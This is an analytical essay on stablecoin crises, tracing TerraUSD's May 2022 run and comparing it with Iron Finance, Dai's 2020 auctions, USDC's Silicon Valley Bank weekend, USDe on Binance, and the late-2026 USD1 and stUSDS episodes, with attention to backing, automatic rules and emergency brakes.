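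Voters had meanwhile loosened the swap contract's daily limit. They raised it from the original $400,000 to $20 million in February 2021, to $135 million after UST briefly lost its peg that May, and to $293 million in February 2022. The limit was meant to stop anyone from profiting by manipulating LUNA's price, so it made sense to raise it as trading on the outside exchanges grew. But to defend against a run, the limit also had to keep up with the amount of UST that holders might want to redeem, and the last increase did not. The limit fell from about 6% of the UST in existence in mid-2021 to 1.6% in May 2022. Whether a tighter or a looser limit would have worked better is disputed, and simulations have since tested both.

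### Three days at the peg

On Saturday 7 May 2022, LUNA's total market value was about $4 billion higher than UST's. The gap had been shrinking since mid-April as cryptocurrency prices fell.

At about 05:00 UTC, an address that Liu and colleagues call wallet A withdrew 45 million UST from Anchor and sent it to Binance. Around noon, wallet B withdrew 175 million and moved it to Ethereum, but did not sell it. Other large depositors began to withdraw that afternoon. Wallet A withdrew more in the late afternoon and evening, and again sent it to Binance.

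Many stablecoin traders on Ethereum used Curve, an exchange where they swapped one coin for another from a shared pool. At 21:44 Terraform removed 150 million UST from Curve's main UST pool because it planned to open a new pool the following week. Four minutes later wallet A withdrew its last 85 million UST and sold it on Curve in one trade, which pushed the price 0.8% below a dollar. More large sales followed, including 150 million of the UST that wallet B had moved at noon, and the discount reached 2.5%. Terraform's trading bots then bought UST and brought the discount back to about 0.5% for the rest of the day.

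Liu and colleagues put the two wallets' withdrawals at 375 million UST in one passage and 400 million in another. The individual amounts they list add up to 360 million if two evening withdrawals were 20 million together, or 380 million if they were 20 million each. All of these totals are about 2% of all UST.

Terraform's removal of 150 million UST has attracted suspicion because of its timing. The removal directly helped the peg slightly, since it left less UST in the pool against the same quantity of other coins, and the discount narrowed a little at that moment. It may still have mattered as a signal. In Morris and Shin's model, a harmless event can start a run if everyone sees it and the system is already weak. Wallet B's behaviour fits that account, because it had prepared to sell ten hours earlier but waited until others were selling.

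For the next two days the price stayed near a dollar while depositors kept withdrawing from Anchor. The Luna Foundation Guard, a non-profit that Kwon had announced in January to hold reserves for UST, owned about 80,300 bitcoin on 6 May. According to its auditors, the foundation and Terraform spent 80,071 bitcoin and about $50 million in other stablecoins, roughly $2.5 billion in all, on UST and LUNA. *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* puts the total above $3 billion, but the auditors' figure is based on a count of the coins.

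The foundation's reserve was outside backing, but it covered only about 14% of the UST in existence. Holders knew that Terraform was drawing on the reserve and that it was much smaller than the deposits in Anchor, so they had a reason to sell while the foundation was still buying.

### The evening of 9 May

Withdrawals from Anchor accelerated late on Monday 9 May. LUNA's market value fell until it equalled that of UST, and at about the same time UST dropped to 75 cents. There were about 350 million LUNA, so the two market values were equal when one LUNA was worth roughly $50.

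The theory's margin, M − U, had reached zero. This point would have no special meaning for investors who had always treated UST as a claim on LUNA. But Liu and colleagues found that many people on social media valued LUNA separately from UST and took the crossing to mean that the network could no longer cover its debts. Anyone could watch the two figures approach each other, so thousands of strangers could have used the crossing as a signal to leave. The timing suggests that they did but doesn't prove it, because the same wave of selling was driving down both prices and could have made them fall together even if nobody had been watching the gap.

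UST recovered to 90 cents on Tuesday and then fell below 35 cents early on Wednesday 11 May, according to CoinDesk's *Terra Founder Do Kwon Supports Community's UST Proposal, LUNA Slides* (2022). That day Kwon wrote that the swap contract had absorbed over 10% of all UST and that the spread had reached 40%.

Between 7 and 13 May, users swapped 7.42 billion UST for LUNA. At the market prices when they were swapped, these were worth $4.65 billion, or about 63 cents each. At face value they come to about 5.5 billion SDR, which is less than the contract could process in one day with the brake fully on, at a spread of 40%. If the published settings are right, the spread can have been that high for no more than about a day in total, and redeemers were charged less for most of the week.

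Most Anchor depositors avoided the contract. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 700 million of Anchor's 12 billion UST went through it, and that most of the rest went to exchanges. Depositors disliked the spread and could not know LUNA's price by the time an exchange let them sell it. But Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to the exchange FTX, swapped 314 million UST in 157 transactions, probably because it could sell LUNA on FTX faster than others could.

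The rest of the swapping was largely arbitrage. Two unidentified programs together swapped 1.1 billion UST, exploiting price gaps between the contract and an exchange on the Terra blockchain, as the designers had hoped traders would. Ten bots that Terraform ran to defend the peg swapped another 825 million UST, about a ninth of the total and more than any single outside address.

These redemptions added LUNA to a market with fewer and fewer buyers. LUNA's supply grew from less than one billion on 11 May to 5.89 trillion by 13 May, when one LUNA was worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent. By then UST had fallen below 20 cents, and less than 2 billion UST remained in Anchor.

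### Who left first

Because balances are public, Liu and colleagues could sort depositors by how much they held on 6 May and follow each group through the week. The largest, addresses with more than 10 million UST, withdrew first and had taken out nearly everything by the end of 12 May. Those with between 1,000 and 10,000 UST started almost two days later and by then still had about half their money in Anchor. The smallest depositors, with less than 1,000 UST, were on average adding money until 10 May.

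The researchers measured losses by valuing each address's Terra tokens at market prices before and after the run and adjusting for transfers in or out.

| UST in Anchor before the run | Addresses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,688 | 46% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10,397 | 37% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 32% |
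| Over 10 million | 109 | 27% |

These figures use a token's market price when it left the address. If someone sent UST to an exchange at 90 cents and held it there until it was worth 20 cents, the figures exclude the later loss. The comparison between groups is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Large depositors were also more experienced, so Liu and colleagues estimated the effects of size and experience separately. Among depositors with similar balances, addresses lost about five percentage points less for each additional exchange they had used, and those that had moved tokens between blockchains lost about four points less. These differences are modest, and size, experience and the age of the address together explain only about 12% of the variation in losses. Much of the rest depended on luck or on things the researchers could not measure.

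Older addresses lost more than newer ones. The owners of the older addresses may have trusted UST because they had seen it recover from its fall in May 2021. The American securities regulator later alleged that a trading firm's undisclosed purchases had helped cause that recovery, and in pleading guilty to fraud in 2025, Kwon admitted that he had concealed the firm's role. If the recovery was why these depositors trusted UST, they had drawn a reasonable conclusion from false evidence that the stabiliser worked.

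All depositors could see the same transactions at the same time. The large holders could interpret them within hours, but many small ones bought UST on 9 and 10 May because it looked cheap. Publishing everything a controller does is evidently not enough to let the people who depend on it protect themselves. Liu and colleagues believe the system's complexity made it hard even for insiders to see how much risk had built up and adjust the system's settings in response.

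### Proposal 1164

On 11 May Kwon endorsed Proposal 1164, which would let the contract redeem UST faster by doubling B to 100 million SDR and halving R to 18 blocks. Each change would double the volume the contract could redeem at a given spread, so together they would quadruple it. This matches Kwon's figures, which showed an increase from $293 million to about $1.2 billion a day. At a spread of 40%, by the same calculation as before, the contract could then have redeemed 23 billion SDR worth of UST a day, more than all the UST that had ever existed.

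The rationale for the proposal was that UST would stay below a dollar until the holders who wanted to leave had left. Terra gave a similar diagnosis in a separate proposal to destroy the UST in its community fund, where it complained that the burning of UST was "too slow to keep pace" with demand (quoted in CoinDesk's *Terra Proposes Token Burn and Increase in Pool Size*, 2022). Supporters of proposal 1164 accepted that faster redemption would lower LUNA's price for a while, but expected the price to recover once UST was back at its peg.

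That argument holds only before the reversal point, when faster redemption still shortens the crisis. By 11 May LUNA had lost nearly all its value while most of the UST was still outstanding, so the proposal would have sped up redemptions when they were probably already doing harm. CoinDesk reported that LUNA fell to $2.20 that day as traders anticipated the extra supply. Supporters of the plan could see the large discount on UST, which seemed to justify faster redemption, but they had no comparable measure of how redemption was affecting LUNA.

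The change came too late to affect the run. Voting on a proposal lasted a week, and the software then applied approved changes automatically (Terra Classic, *About the Terra Protocol*). On the morning of 12 May, the proposal had enough votes to pass but six days of voting left (The Block, *Terra outlines stablecoin support measures as Luna slides below 10 cents*, 2022). It could not have taken effect before about 18 May, but the validators switched off the swap contract on 13 May.

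Proposal 1164 did eventually take effect. cpy-amm's *How Terra Market Module works*, a guide to a programming library, includes settings read from the live blockchain after the crash. The base pool was 100 million SDR and the recovery period was 18 blocks, as the proposal specified, but by then nobody could use the contract these settings governed. The old settings were still in force on 12 May, when Terraform was promoting the change. Sources that give that date for the removal of the redemption limit are therefore wrong.

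Market-Module-2-0's *Terra Classic Market-Module 2.0* (2025), a plan to rebuild the swap contract, states that raising the base pool and shortening the recovery period let traders create LUNA faster than the market could absorb it. Proposal 1164 cannot be to blame for this, because traders created nearly six trillion LUNA under the settings that voters had approved in February, when conditions were calm.

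### Redemptions that created votes

LUNA was also the voting token. Owners could stake it by locking it up with a validator, and each staked LUNA carried one vote. Stakes also determined each validator's weight in confirming transactions. Every redemption therefore issued new LUNA, at a falling price, that could be staked to vote on the contract that had carried out the redemption.

Before the run, the risk of a governance attack hardly mattered because buying a majority would have cost billions of dollars. yyctrader reports in *Terra Temporarily Halts Blockchain To Prevent Governance Attack* that by 12 May there were about 34 billion LUNA, up from some 350 million on 9 May, and each was worth two cents. Putting a proposal to the vote required a deposit of 50 LUNA, which had cost about $4,000 a week earlier and now cost $1.

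Terraform staked 240 million LUNA to defend the network. On 9 May that would have been about two thirds of all LUNA, but by the afternoon of 12 May it was less than 1%. LUNA was then worth two cents, so an attacker could have matched the stake for $4.8 million. One developer warned on Twitter at the time that $4 million would be enough to take over the chain. Blockworks' *Terra Community Halts and Patches Chain To Protect What’s Left* describes the same danger, with the share of LUNA staked with validators shrinking as the total supply grew.

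Liu and colleagues found that Terraform had obtained much of its new LUNA by redeeming UST to keep its dominant position. This made sense for the company, but the redemptions created more LUNA and made votes cheaper for others to buy.

### Two halts

At about 16:00 UTC on 12 May, the validators stopped the blockchain at block 7,603,700. According to the statement reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Terra Halts Validators. Is it the End?* (2022), they did so "to prevent governance attacks", because inflation had made an attack cheap. Within two hours they had restarted it with a patch that blocked new staking and new validators and closed a set of links to other blockchains.

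The swap contract was still running. Over the next eight hours the blockchain added only 4,089 blocks (Fortune, 2022) before the validators stopped it again at about 02:00 UTC on 13 May. If the LUNA supply was near 34 billion at the first halt and 5.89 trillion at the end, more than 99% of all LUNA was created in those eight hours.

Those last redemptions need not have been large in dollar terms. At an oracle price of a hundredth of a cent, redeeming one million UST creates 10 billion LUNA before the fee. By then most of LUNA's value was already gone, and a complete stop at the first halt would not have restored it. But it would have protected the people who bought LUNA during those eight hours, believing that the restart meant the worst was over. The validators dealt quickly with a real threat to control of the network, but their patch did not stop the process that had caused it.

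People switched off the swap contract, which served as the stabiliser, six days into the run. It was off when the blockchain resumed at 11:27 UTC on 13 May, as CoinDesk's *Terra Blockchain Resumes Following 9-Hour Halt* (2022) reports. One main reason was that the contract was running out of decimal places, according to *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic*, written by volunteers who took over the software.

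The volunteers also point out that the first patch changed the protocol without the published proposal and vote that Terra's rules required. They do not accuse anyone of bad faith, and it is hard to see what else the validators could have done. The official procedure took a week, longer than the six-day run, and relied on votes whose price the run was driving down. Terra had no emergency procedure that was both fast and authorised, so the validators improvised.

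The ban on new staking remained in force for months. In June 2022, all the voting power came from about 321 million LUNA, roughly one in 18,000 of the nearly six trillion tokens in existence. The ban prevented a takeover, but it also kept almost everyone who had bought LUNA during or after the crash from voting.

The network's voters later approved the 2025 plan to rebuild the swap contract, with 50% in favour, 20% against and most of the rest abstaining, according to validator.info's *Terra Classic Market Module 2.0 (no-mint version)*. Under that plan, the contract creates no tokens. It pays from a pool filled in advance and stops swaps once the pool is empty. It values UST at its market price instead of a dollar, and it switches off if the validators reporting prices hold less than half the voting power for 25 blocks in a row.

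## Other stablecoins under stress and what made the difference

Several other stablecoins had more outside backing than TerraUSD when they faced crises, and most of them still exist. Comparing them with TerraUSD requires knowing what backed each coin, what its automatic rule did under pressure, what could slow or stop that rule, and who stepped in.

### Iron Finance, June 2021

IRON was partly algorithmic. About three quarters of its backing was USDC, the reserve-backed dollar coin that Circle issues. The rest was TITAN, a token that IRON's operator, Iron Finance, created. Adams and Ibert (2022) traced the collapse in *Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins*, using transactions on the Polygon blockchain, which they could observe every two seconds.

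To create one IRON, a user handed over 75 cents in USDC and 25 cents' worth of TITAN. Redeeming an IRON returned roughly the same mixture. The TITAN part was 0.005 tokens when TITAN was at $50 and 25 tokens when it was at one cent. Redemptions therefore diluted TITAN as they diluted LUNA, but only a quarter of each redemption had this effect.

The contract valued TITAN at its average price over the previous ten minutes, so that nobody could cheat it by moving the price for a moment. When TITAN fell quickly, this average lagged behind the market. Let s be the market price and T the ten-minute average. TITAN that the contract counted as 25 cents was then really worth 25 × s/T cents, so the true cost of creating one IRON, in dollars, was

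0.75 + 0.25 × s/T

Redeeming an IRON brought in the same amount.

| Market price of TITAN, as a share of its average | True cost of creating an IRON, or proceeds of redeeming one |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 |
| 80% | $0.95 |
| 60% | $0.90 |
| 20% | $0.80 |

If TITAN had averaged $50 and was now selling for $30, a trader could create IRON for 90 cents and profit by selling it for anything above that. Adams and Ibert consider this the main reason the peg broke. During the run, traders could profit from creating IRON even when it was already below a dollar, and the new coins pushed its price lower. Once IRON traded for less than the formula's value, redeeming it became profitable instead, which put more TITAN on the market.

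TITAN had risen by more than 600% in the week before, helped by a blog post from the investor Mark Cuban. According to Iron Finance's post-mortem, the trouble began at about 10:00 UTC on 16 June, when some large holders started selling TITAN for IRON and IRON for USDC. TITAN dropped from about $65 to $30 in two hours, then climbed back to about $52, and IRON regained its peg. At around 15:00 large holders sold again. This time many others rushed to redeem IRON and sell the TITAN they received, and within hours TITAN was worth almost nothing. Iron Finance used spare reserves to buy TITAN, but the price spiked only briefly.

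As with Anchor's depositors, the largest accounts left first. The top tenth by size sold or redeemed nearly all their IRON between the mornings of 16 and 17 June, while smaller accounts were buying.

To correct a falling peg, the contract raised the share of USDC required for new coins by 0.25% an hour while IRON traded below a dollar. If that means percentage points, going from 75% to 100% would have taken 100 hours, and the run was over in less than a day. Adams and Ibert suggest that an immediate move to 100% could in principle have stopped it. That would have closed the loophole, since nobody could then have created IRON with overvalued TITAN. But redemptions paid out according to the USDC in the reserve, and a higher requirement for new coins would not have added any, so existing coins would still have had only about 75 cents of outside backing each.

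The contract divided by TITAN's price to calculate how many tokens to give a redeemer. As the price approached zero, redemptions created trillions of TITAN. When the contract's price reading reached zero, its code blocked all redemptions, and Iron Finance had to wait 12 hours before it could change that. Holders therefore could not collect the USDC, although it was still there.

IRON temporarily fell below 75 cents, which Adams and Ibert interpret as an overreaction by investors. The blocked redemptions may explain part of the drop, because nobody could buy IRON at 65 cents and redeem it through the contract for 75. The price later settled at around 75 cents. Partial outside backing had not prevented the run, but it limited holders' losses, a protection UST's holders never had.

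Iron Finance was running the same code on another blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, with a partner token called STEEL instead of TITAN. Traders could not arbitrage between the two versions. STEEL also fell on 16 June, but less abruptly and on smaller volume, and the Binance version of IRON kept its peg. Adams and Ibert call the Binance version a natural control group. They conclude that a general loss of trust in the company or its mechanism did not cause the run, and point instead to TITAN's earlier boom and the first large sales. The same rule, delay and slow brake did no visible harm on Binance Smart Chain but helped to destroy the coin on the other blockchain, apparently because only the second received a large enough shock.

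### The rescue of TerraUSD in May 2021

UST had lost its peg a few weeks before IRON did. On 19 May 2021 China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, and LUNA fell from $16 to $4, which brought its total market value close to that of UST. UST fell to a 10% discount on Curve. Liu and colleagues found that wealthier depositors were leaving Anchor while small ones kept depositing, as they would a year later. The episode was over by 25 May.

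Four addresses, whose owners Liu and colleagues do not name, had bought 135 million UST on Curve during the slide. Without those purchases the discount would have been much larger. The swap contract was meant to attract independent arbitrage but attracted little, because its fee rose with the discount, as it would again in 2022. Terraform made nearly all the swaps itself and presumably kept the LUNA.

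Terraform redeemed without selling, so its swaps did little to push the system towards its reversal point. An ordinary holder who panicked would have sold at once.

The SEC, the American securities regulator, later alleged that Jump Trading, a large trading firm, had also bought a net 62 million UST between 23 and 27 May and had received tokens from Terraform at 40 cents each in return. In December 2024 a Jump subsidiary, Tai Mo Shan, agreed to pay $123 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying them. Kwon's later admission that he had concealed Jump's role leaves little doubt that the purchases happened, but it is harder to establish whether UST would have recovered without them.

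Liu and colleagues attribute the 2021 recovery mainly to UST's small size. With only about two billion UST in existence, Terraform could act as a lender of last resort. But the four addresses' purchases in 2021 came to about 7% of all UST, while Terraform and its foundation spent the equivalent of about 14% in May 2022. The comparison is rough, since the first figure leaves out Terraform's own swaps and the second includes some money spent on LUNA. Still, it suggests that secrecy also helped. Traders in 2021 took the recovery as proof that the mechanism worked, but in 2022 they knew who was buying and how limited the money was.

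UST's recovery depended on a paid buyer and on a redeemer willing to hold its LUNA, which was a reason to add outside backing or keep the system small. The public price chart would have looked the same if the swap contract had restored the peg by itself, which would have been some reason to let the system grow. Over the following year the supply of UST grew roughly ninefold, although Anchor's interest rate probably had more to do with that growth than confidence in the peg did. Any automatic controller can seem more reliable than it is if people quietly correct its failures and the log shows only that the system recovered.

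### Dai's auctions in March 2020

Dai's first serious crisis came on 12 March 2020, when Ether fell from about $195 to about $112 as markets panicked over the pandemic. Thousands of loans no longer had enough Ether behind them, so Maker, the protocol that issued Dai, began to auction the collateral.

Bidding programs offered Dai for lots of up to 50 Ether. A bid won if nobody raised it within ten minutes. Each bid was an Ethereum transaction, and so many people were trying to trade that day that fees soared and transactions with ordinary fees sat in a queue. Some bidding programs did not raise their fees, and others ran out of Dai. A few bidders discovered that they could win by offering almost nothing, because competing bids did not arrive in time.

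Suppose 50 Ether, worth $130 each, secured a debt of 4,300 Dai. A normal auction would have recovered the 4,300 Dai, plus a penalty, and returned most of the remaining $2,200 or so to the borrower. With a winning bid of zero, the borrower lost $6,500 worth of Ether, and the rule meant to remove risky debt instead left 4,300 Dai in circulation with no collateral behind them.

A count published that month under the name Whiterabbit found that 1,462 auctions, more than a third of the total, had ended in zero bids, disposing of about $8.3 million worth of Ether. It is unclear how much of the congestion was deliberate. Blocknative, a company that monitors pending transactions, later reported signs that some bots had flooded the queue in ways that kept other people's transactions stuck.

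Dai rose well above a dollar because borrowers and bidders all needed it at once, as Klages-Mundt and Minca's model of forced buying had predicted. Maker was left with a deficit of five to six million Dai, which it covered by creating and selling 20,980 units of MKR, its voting token, for about 5.3 million Dai. A group of investors stood ready to bid if nobody else did.

This remedy resembled Terra's in that the protocol printed its own token to cover a shortfall, but the scale was smaller. At the average sale price of about $253, all the MKR in existence was worth about $250 million, so the sale diluted its owners by about 2%. Ether also still backed most of Dai's debt after the crash. A partner token can evidently absorb a small loss without trouble, but this is little evidence of what would happen if it had to back every coin.

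Before the crash, Maker's only way to stop completely was an emergency shutdown that would have wound up the whole system. Its price feed was also deliberately delayed by an hour, to give people time to react if someone fed it a false price. In the days after the crash, voters increased the size of the auction lots from 50 to 500 Ether, so that fewer transactions were needed, and extended the bidding time from ten minutes to six hours. They gave themselves the power to suspend liquidations without the usual waiting period, and they accepted USDC as collateral so that people could create Dai even when nobody wanted to borrow against Ether.

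In 2021 Maker replaced these auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys, so a bid of zero can no longer win just because there are too few bidders. Maker also added a circuit breaker that makes use of the hour's delay in price updates. The delay could leave the system acting on an old price, but it also meant the next price was known in advance. If the next price is below the current one by more than a set tolerance, anyone can halt new auctions of that collateral.

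In September 2020 MKR holders voted against compensating the borrowers who had lost their Ether. The coin had survived, but partly at the expense of these borrowers, who had no say in how the auctions worked.

### Waiting for the banks, March 2023

Three years later, USDC came under stress from outside the blockchain. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and that night Circle announced that $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion backing USDC was on deposit there. Circle's dollar redemptions depended on banks that would not open until Monday. Coinbase, an exchange where customers normally swapped USDC for dollars one for one, suspended those conversions for the weekend.

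USDC still traded around the clock on exchanges and blockchains, and by Saturday morning it had dropped to about 87 cents. Even if Circle had lost the entire deposit, the other reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin. As with IRON, the price had fallen below the value of the remaining backing while nobody could redeem. The delay hurt anyone who had to sell that weekend, and the low price probably frightened others into selling.

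The delay also prevented something worse. While it was unclear whether the $3.3 billion was lost, each holder who redeemed for a full dollar would have left a larger share of the possible loss to everyone else. Had the whole deposit been lost and Circle made up none of it, the reserves would have been worth the following:

| USDC redeemed for a full dollar first | Reserves left per remaining coin |
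|---|---|
| None | $0.92 |
| $20 billion | $0.84 |
| $30 billion | $0.67 |

These figures don't account for how hard it is to sell reserves quickly. Holders who redeem first gain at the expense of the rest, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model of a bank, so pausing redemptions for everyone can be fairer than continuing to pay at par.

On Saturday Circle promised to cover any shortfall from its own resources. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have access to all their money the next morning. USDC returned almost to a dollar, and Circle began to work through the backlog of redemptions on Monday. The weekend therefore seems to have helped those who stayed, but mainly because it gave the government time to decide. A similar pause without a guarantee might only have lengthened the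 queue on Monday.

Dai fell to roughly 90 cents over the same weekend. Maker had a facility that exchanged USDC for newly created Dai, one for one and without a fee. It had introduced this in late 2020, in response to an earlier crisis, because Dai kept trading above a dollar, and it worked well for that purpose. When USDC dropped to 90 cents, large numbers of people used the facility to swap USDC for Dai that was still worth more. This pulled Dai down and left Maker holding more USDC.

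The facility had a rate limit, but it still allowed 950 million new Dai a day. On Saturday Maker's delegates proposed cutting the limit to 250 million and adding a 1% fee. The lower limit was the more useful part, because a 1% fee does not deter anyone from swapping a coin that trades at a 10% discount. At the time, Maker's rules imposed a 48-hour wait on most changes, so these were very unlikely to take effect before the government's announcement solved the problem. If USDC had really been worth 90 cents, Maker would have kept accepting it at a dollar, up to 950 million a day, during the wait.

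### USDe on Binance, October 2025

USDe has more complicated outside backing. Its issuer, Ethena, holds cryptocurrencies and other stablecoins, and sells futures so that any loss from a fall in the cryptocurrencies' price is matched by a profit on the futures. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and exchanges force-closed some $19 billion of customers' leveraged positions within a day. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on Curve.

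Many Binance customers had used USDe as collateral for loans, and Binance valued it at the price in its own order book. At 65 cents, for example, a customer's 100,000 USDe held against a $70,000 debt would appear to be worth only $65,000, so the exchange's software would sell it, although Ethena would still pay about $100,000 for it. Each forced sale protects the exchange against one bad debt but lowers the price in the same order book, which makes other customers' collateral look inadequate too and so creates more bad debts.

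Ethena's founder, Guy Young, said redemptions had worked normally throughout, with about $2 billion redeemed in 24 hours. He blamed Binance's use of its own order book and problems with deposits and withdrawals there, which kept traders from buying cheap USDe on Binance and selling it elsewhere. Binance acknowledged some technical faults but said the wider market had reached its lowest point by 21:21 UTC, about 15 minutes before USDe's severe fall began. If so, USDe's fall cannot have caused the crash, though it may have added to the losses of people who used it as collateral.

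Others still disagree about the cause. Some traders suspected a deliberate attack on Binance's pricing method, which the exchange had already said it would change for two other tokens. In January 2026 Star Xu, the founder of the rival exchange OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12% on USDe and encouraged customers to borrow against their USDe to buy more. Nobody has published account-level records like those Liu and colleagues assembled for Terra, because most of the relevant trades took place inside an exchange.

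The exchanges had another automatic rule that could have damaged the backing directly. When a bankrupt customer's losses exceed an exchange's insurance fund, the exchange may close other customers' profitable positions to balance its books. Ethena's futures were profitable because prices were falling. If exchanges had closed enough of them, Ethena's cryptocurrencies would have been unprotected in a crash. Ethena reported afterwards that its backing still exceeded its liabilities, so this did not happen on a damaging scale.

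Binance paid customers about $283 million in compensation. It also said it would include redemption values in its price index and set a minimum price for USDe. A minimum price prevents needless liquidations if the coin is sound, but it would make the exchange overvalue USDe if the backing failed.

### USD1 and stUSDS, November 2026

USD1 belongs to World Liberty Financial, a company backed by the Trump family, and has a conventional reserve of cash and short-term government debt. The custodian BitGo issues and redeems it for institutional clients. StableRadar's *USD1 (World Liberty Financial)* cites an accountant's report that put the reserves at $4.417 billion on 30 September 2026, about $400,000 more than the value of the redeemable tokens. By 28 November the coin's market value was $2.62 billion. If both figures count the same tokens, holders had redeemed about $1.8 billion in two months.

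USD1 fell to a low of about 94 cents on the large exchanges at around 07:05 UTC on Saturday 28 November. By 08:36 the median price across three exchanges was back within half a cent of a dollar. The size of the fall depends on which trades are counted. The lowest swap on any blockchain was at 81 cents, but it was for a hundredth of a token. Among swaps of at least 10,000 USD1 on the same blockchain, the lowest price was 95 cents. An automatic rule that reacted to the lowest recorded price would have treated a trade worth less than a penny as a sign of a much deeper crisis.

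Arbitrage on USD1 seems to have worked as the designers of reserve-backed coins intend. According to EconoTimes' *Jump Crypto Redeems More Than 43.26 Million USD1* (2026), Jump Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the firm that secretly supported UST in 2021, bought USD1 below a dollar and redeemed it through BitGo at face value. Unlike in 2021, it needed no special payment from the issuer, because it could redeem the coins for dollars at a profit.

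The amount redeemed is less certain than the headline implies. Jump withdrew 43.26 million USD1 from exchanges. StableRadar counted about 42.6 million USD1 destroyed between 05:00 and 07:50, just before EconoTimes published, but some of those tokens were only being moved between blockchains, not redeemed. Jump may have redeemed the rest later. The blockchain also does not show when any dollars left the reserve, which matters because it was a Saturday. Under its terms, BitGo promises a dollar for each USD1 but does not guarantee the token's price on other platforms. Gate, an exchange, acknowledged a "temporary depeg" and said that withdrawals were working normally.

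The cause of the fall is also unclear. CBS News' *Trump-backed World Liberty Financial's crypto token continues to slide Monday* (2026) reports that World Liberty's other token, WLFI, had dropped from $0.035 late on Friday to $0.017 by midday on Saturday. WLFI did not back USD1, but USD1 holders may have worried about a company whose own token was collapsing. Even two hours below a dollar can be expensive for a business with bills to pay. PYMNTS's *USD1’s Slide to 94 Cents Shows What Stablecoins Can Cost Corporate Treasurers* (2026) argues that companies might need to hold extra cash for such episodes, which would offset some of what they save by using stablecoins.

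People who had lent out their USD1 were worse off than those who simply held it. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter critical of World Liberty, cites an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery of the lending service Dolomite, where World Liberty was a large borrower. Dolomite's USD1 pool ran out of available coins on 29 November, with $105 million of deposits still in it. World Liberty repaid about $26 million in ten transactions, and nearly every time other depositors withdrew the money within a minute. World Liberty had also used its own deposit to cancel $60 million of its debt, which a depositor without a loan could not do. Dolomite says it has suffered no bad debt and that depositors have been withdrawing as coins become available.

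One of Dolomite's automatic rules apparently did nothing. Bitquery found that a large loan secured by WLFI spent almost eight hours below the level at which liquidation should have been possible, but nobody liquidated it. WLFireside does not establish why. Selling that much WLFI would have pushed its price down further, so the inaction may have prevented a spiral like the one that hit Dai's borrowers. It also exposed the lenders to further falls in WLFI's price. World Liberty's chief technology officer co-founded Dolomite, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether anyone influenced the outcome, though nobody has shown that anyone did.

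A similar shortage had already trapped depositors at Sky, which was called Maker until 2024. Sky's newer stablecoin is USDS, and stUSDS is a share in a pool that lends USDS to borrowers who post Sky's own token as collateral. Depositors can withdraw only what has not been lent out. EconoTimes' *Rune-Linked Debt Leaves Sky’s stUSDS Pool 99.99% Utilized* (2026) reported that virtually all of the pool's roughly $158.7 million was on loan, and traced $77.1 million of the debt to a wallet linked to Sky's co-founder, Rune Christensen.

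When Christensen repaid $3 million on 23 November, depositors withdrew all of it in 24 seconds (Wise, 2026, *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds*). Shared in proportion to deposits, the repayment would have returned just under 2% of each depositor's money. Instead, it went to whoever was fastest, probably people running automated programs. An empty pool stops withdrawals, but a first-come rule gives all depositors a reason to keep trying to withdraw, including those who would have been content to wait for a fair share.

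USDS itself stayed close to a dollar. Iqbal (2026) points out in *USDS peg holds as Sky stUSDS withdrawals stall* that any losses on the loans would fall on the pool's depositors, not on ordinary holders of USDS. This separation seems to have worked, although the loans were a small part of Sky's business and no larger loss has tested it.

At the end of the month, Sky stopped all new borrowing so that nobody could borrow the returning money before depositors could withdraw it, according to EconoTimes' *Sky Sets stUSDS Debt Ceiling to Zero After $69.4 Million Repayments* (2026). It also proposed using an emergency process to move $25 million into the pool before the regular vote on 3 December. Terra had no such process in 2022. But most of the relief came from the main borrower. EconoTimes' *Sky Co-Founder Rune Christensen Repays $69 Million* (2026) reports that Christensen sold most of his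 Sky tokens to the investment firm Galaxy and repaid about $69 million, which reopened withdrawals after about two weeks. According to Wise, the pool was close to empty for "weeks" before the first repayment, so depositors may have waited longer.

### Brakes and backing

This handful of chosen cases cannot show whether brakes such as pauses and limits save stablecoins, because it cannot separate their effect from that of good backing. USDC had a weekend's pause, sound reserves apart from one deposit, and a government guarantee, and any two of these might have been enough. USD1 recovered in about two hours with no general pause, but nobody had credible evidence of a shortfall in its reserves. TerraUSD had a brake in both 2021 and 2022 but survived only in 2021.

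These cases are also a biased sample, because people write about failures and narrow escapes but rarely about a limit that prevented a run from starting. The shocks differed in size, and some rescuers had more money than others. Comparing IRON with its counterpart on the Binance blockchain comes closest to a controlled test, but both versions had the same brake and faced different shocks. Isolating a brake's effect would require changing the brake while keeping the backing, the holders and the shock the same.

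The evidence that outside backing mattered is somewhat better, because it also includes what holders had left at the end. Each IRON coin was still backed by 75 cents of USDC after TITAN had become worthless. UST's holders relied mainly on a token that lost its value in the same week that UST collapsed.

| Episode | Backing | What the automatic rule did | Brake | Who stepped in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
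| Dai, March 2020 | Ether worth more than the debt | Auctioned collateral, often for nothing | Full shutdown only | Voters and buyers of MKR | Coin survived; many borrowers lost their collateral |
| TerraUSD, May 2021 | LUNA | Swapped UST for LUNA, mostly for Terraform | Rising fee | Terraform and Jump, secretly | 10% discount on Curve, then recovery |
| IRON, June 2021 | About 75% USDC, 25% TITAN | Created and redeemed coins at an outdated TITAN price | USDC share rose 0.25% an hour | Iron Finance, briefly | Settled near 75 cents |
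| TerraUSD, May 2022 | LUNA and a small bitcoin reserve | Created trillions of LUNA | Rising fee | Terraform and its foundation, openly | Collapse |
| USDC, March 2023 | Cash and government debt, 8% of it in a failed bank | Redemption at a dollar, when banks were open | Weekend closure | US government | About 87 cents, then recovery |
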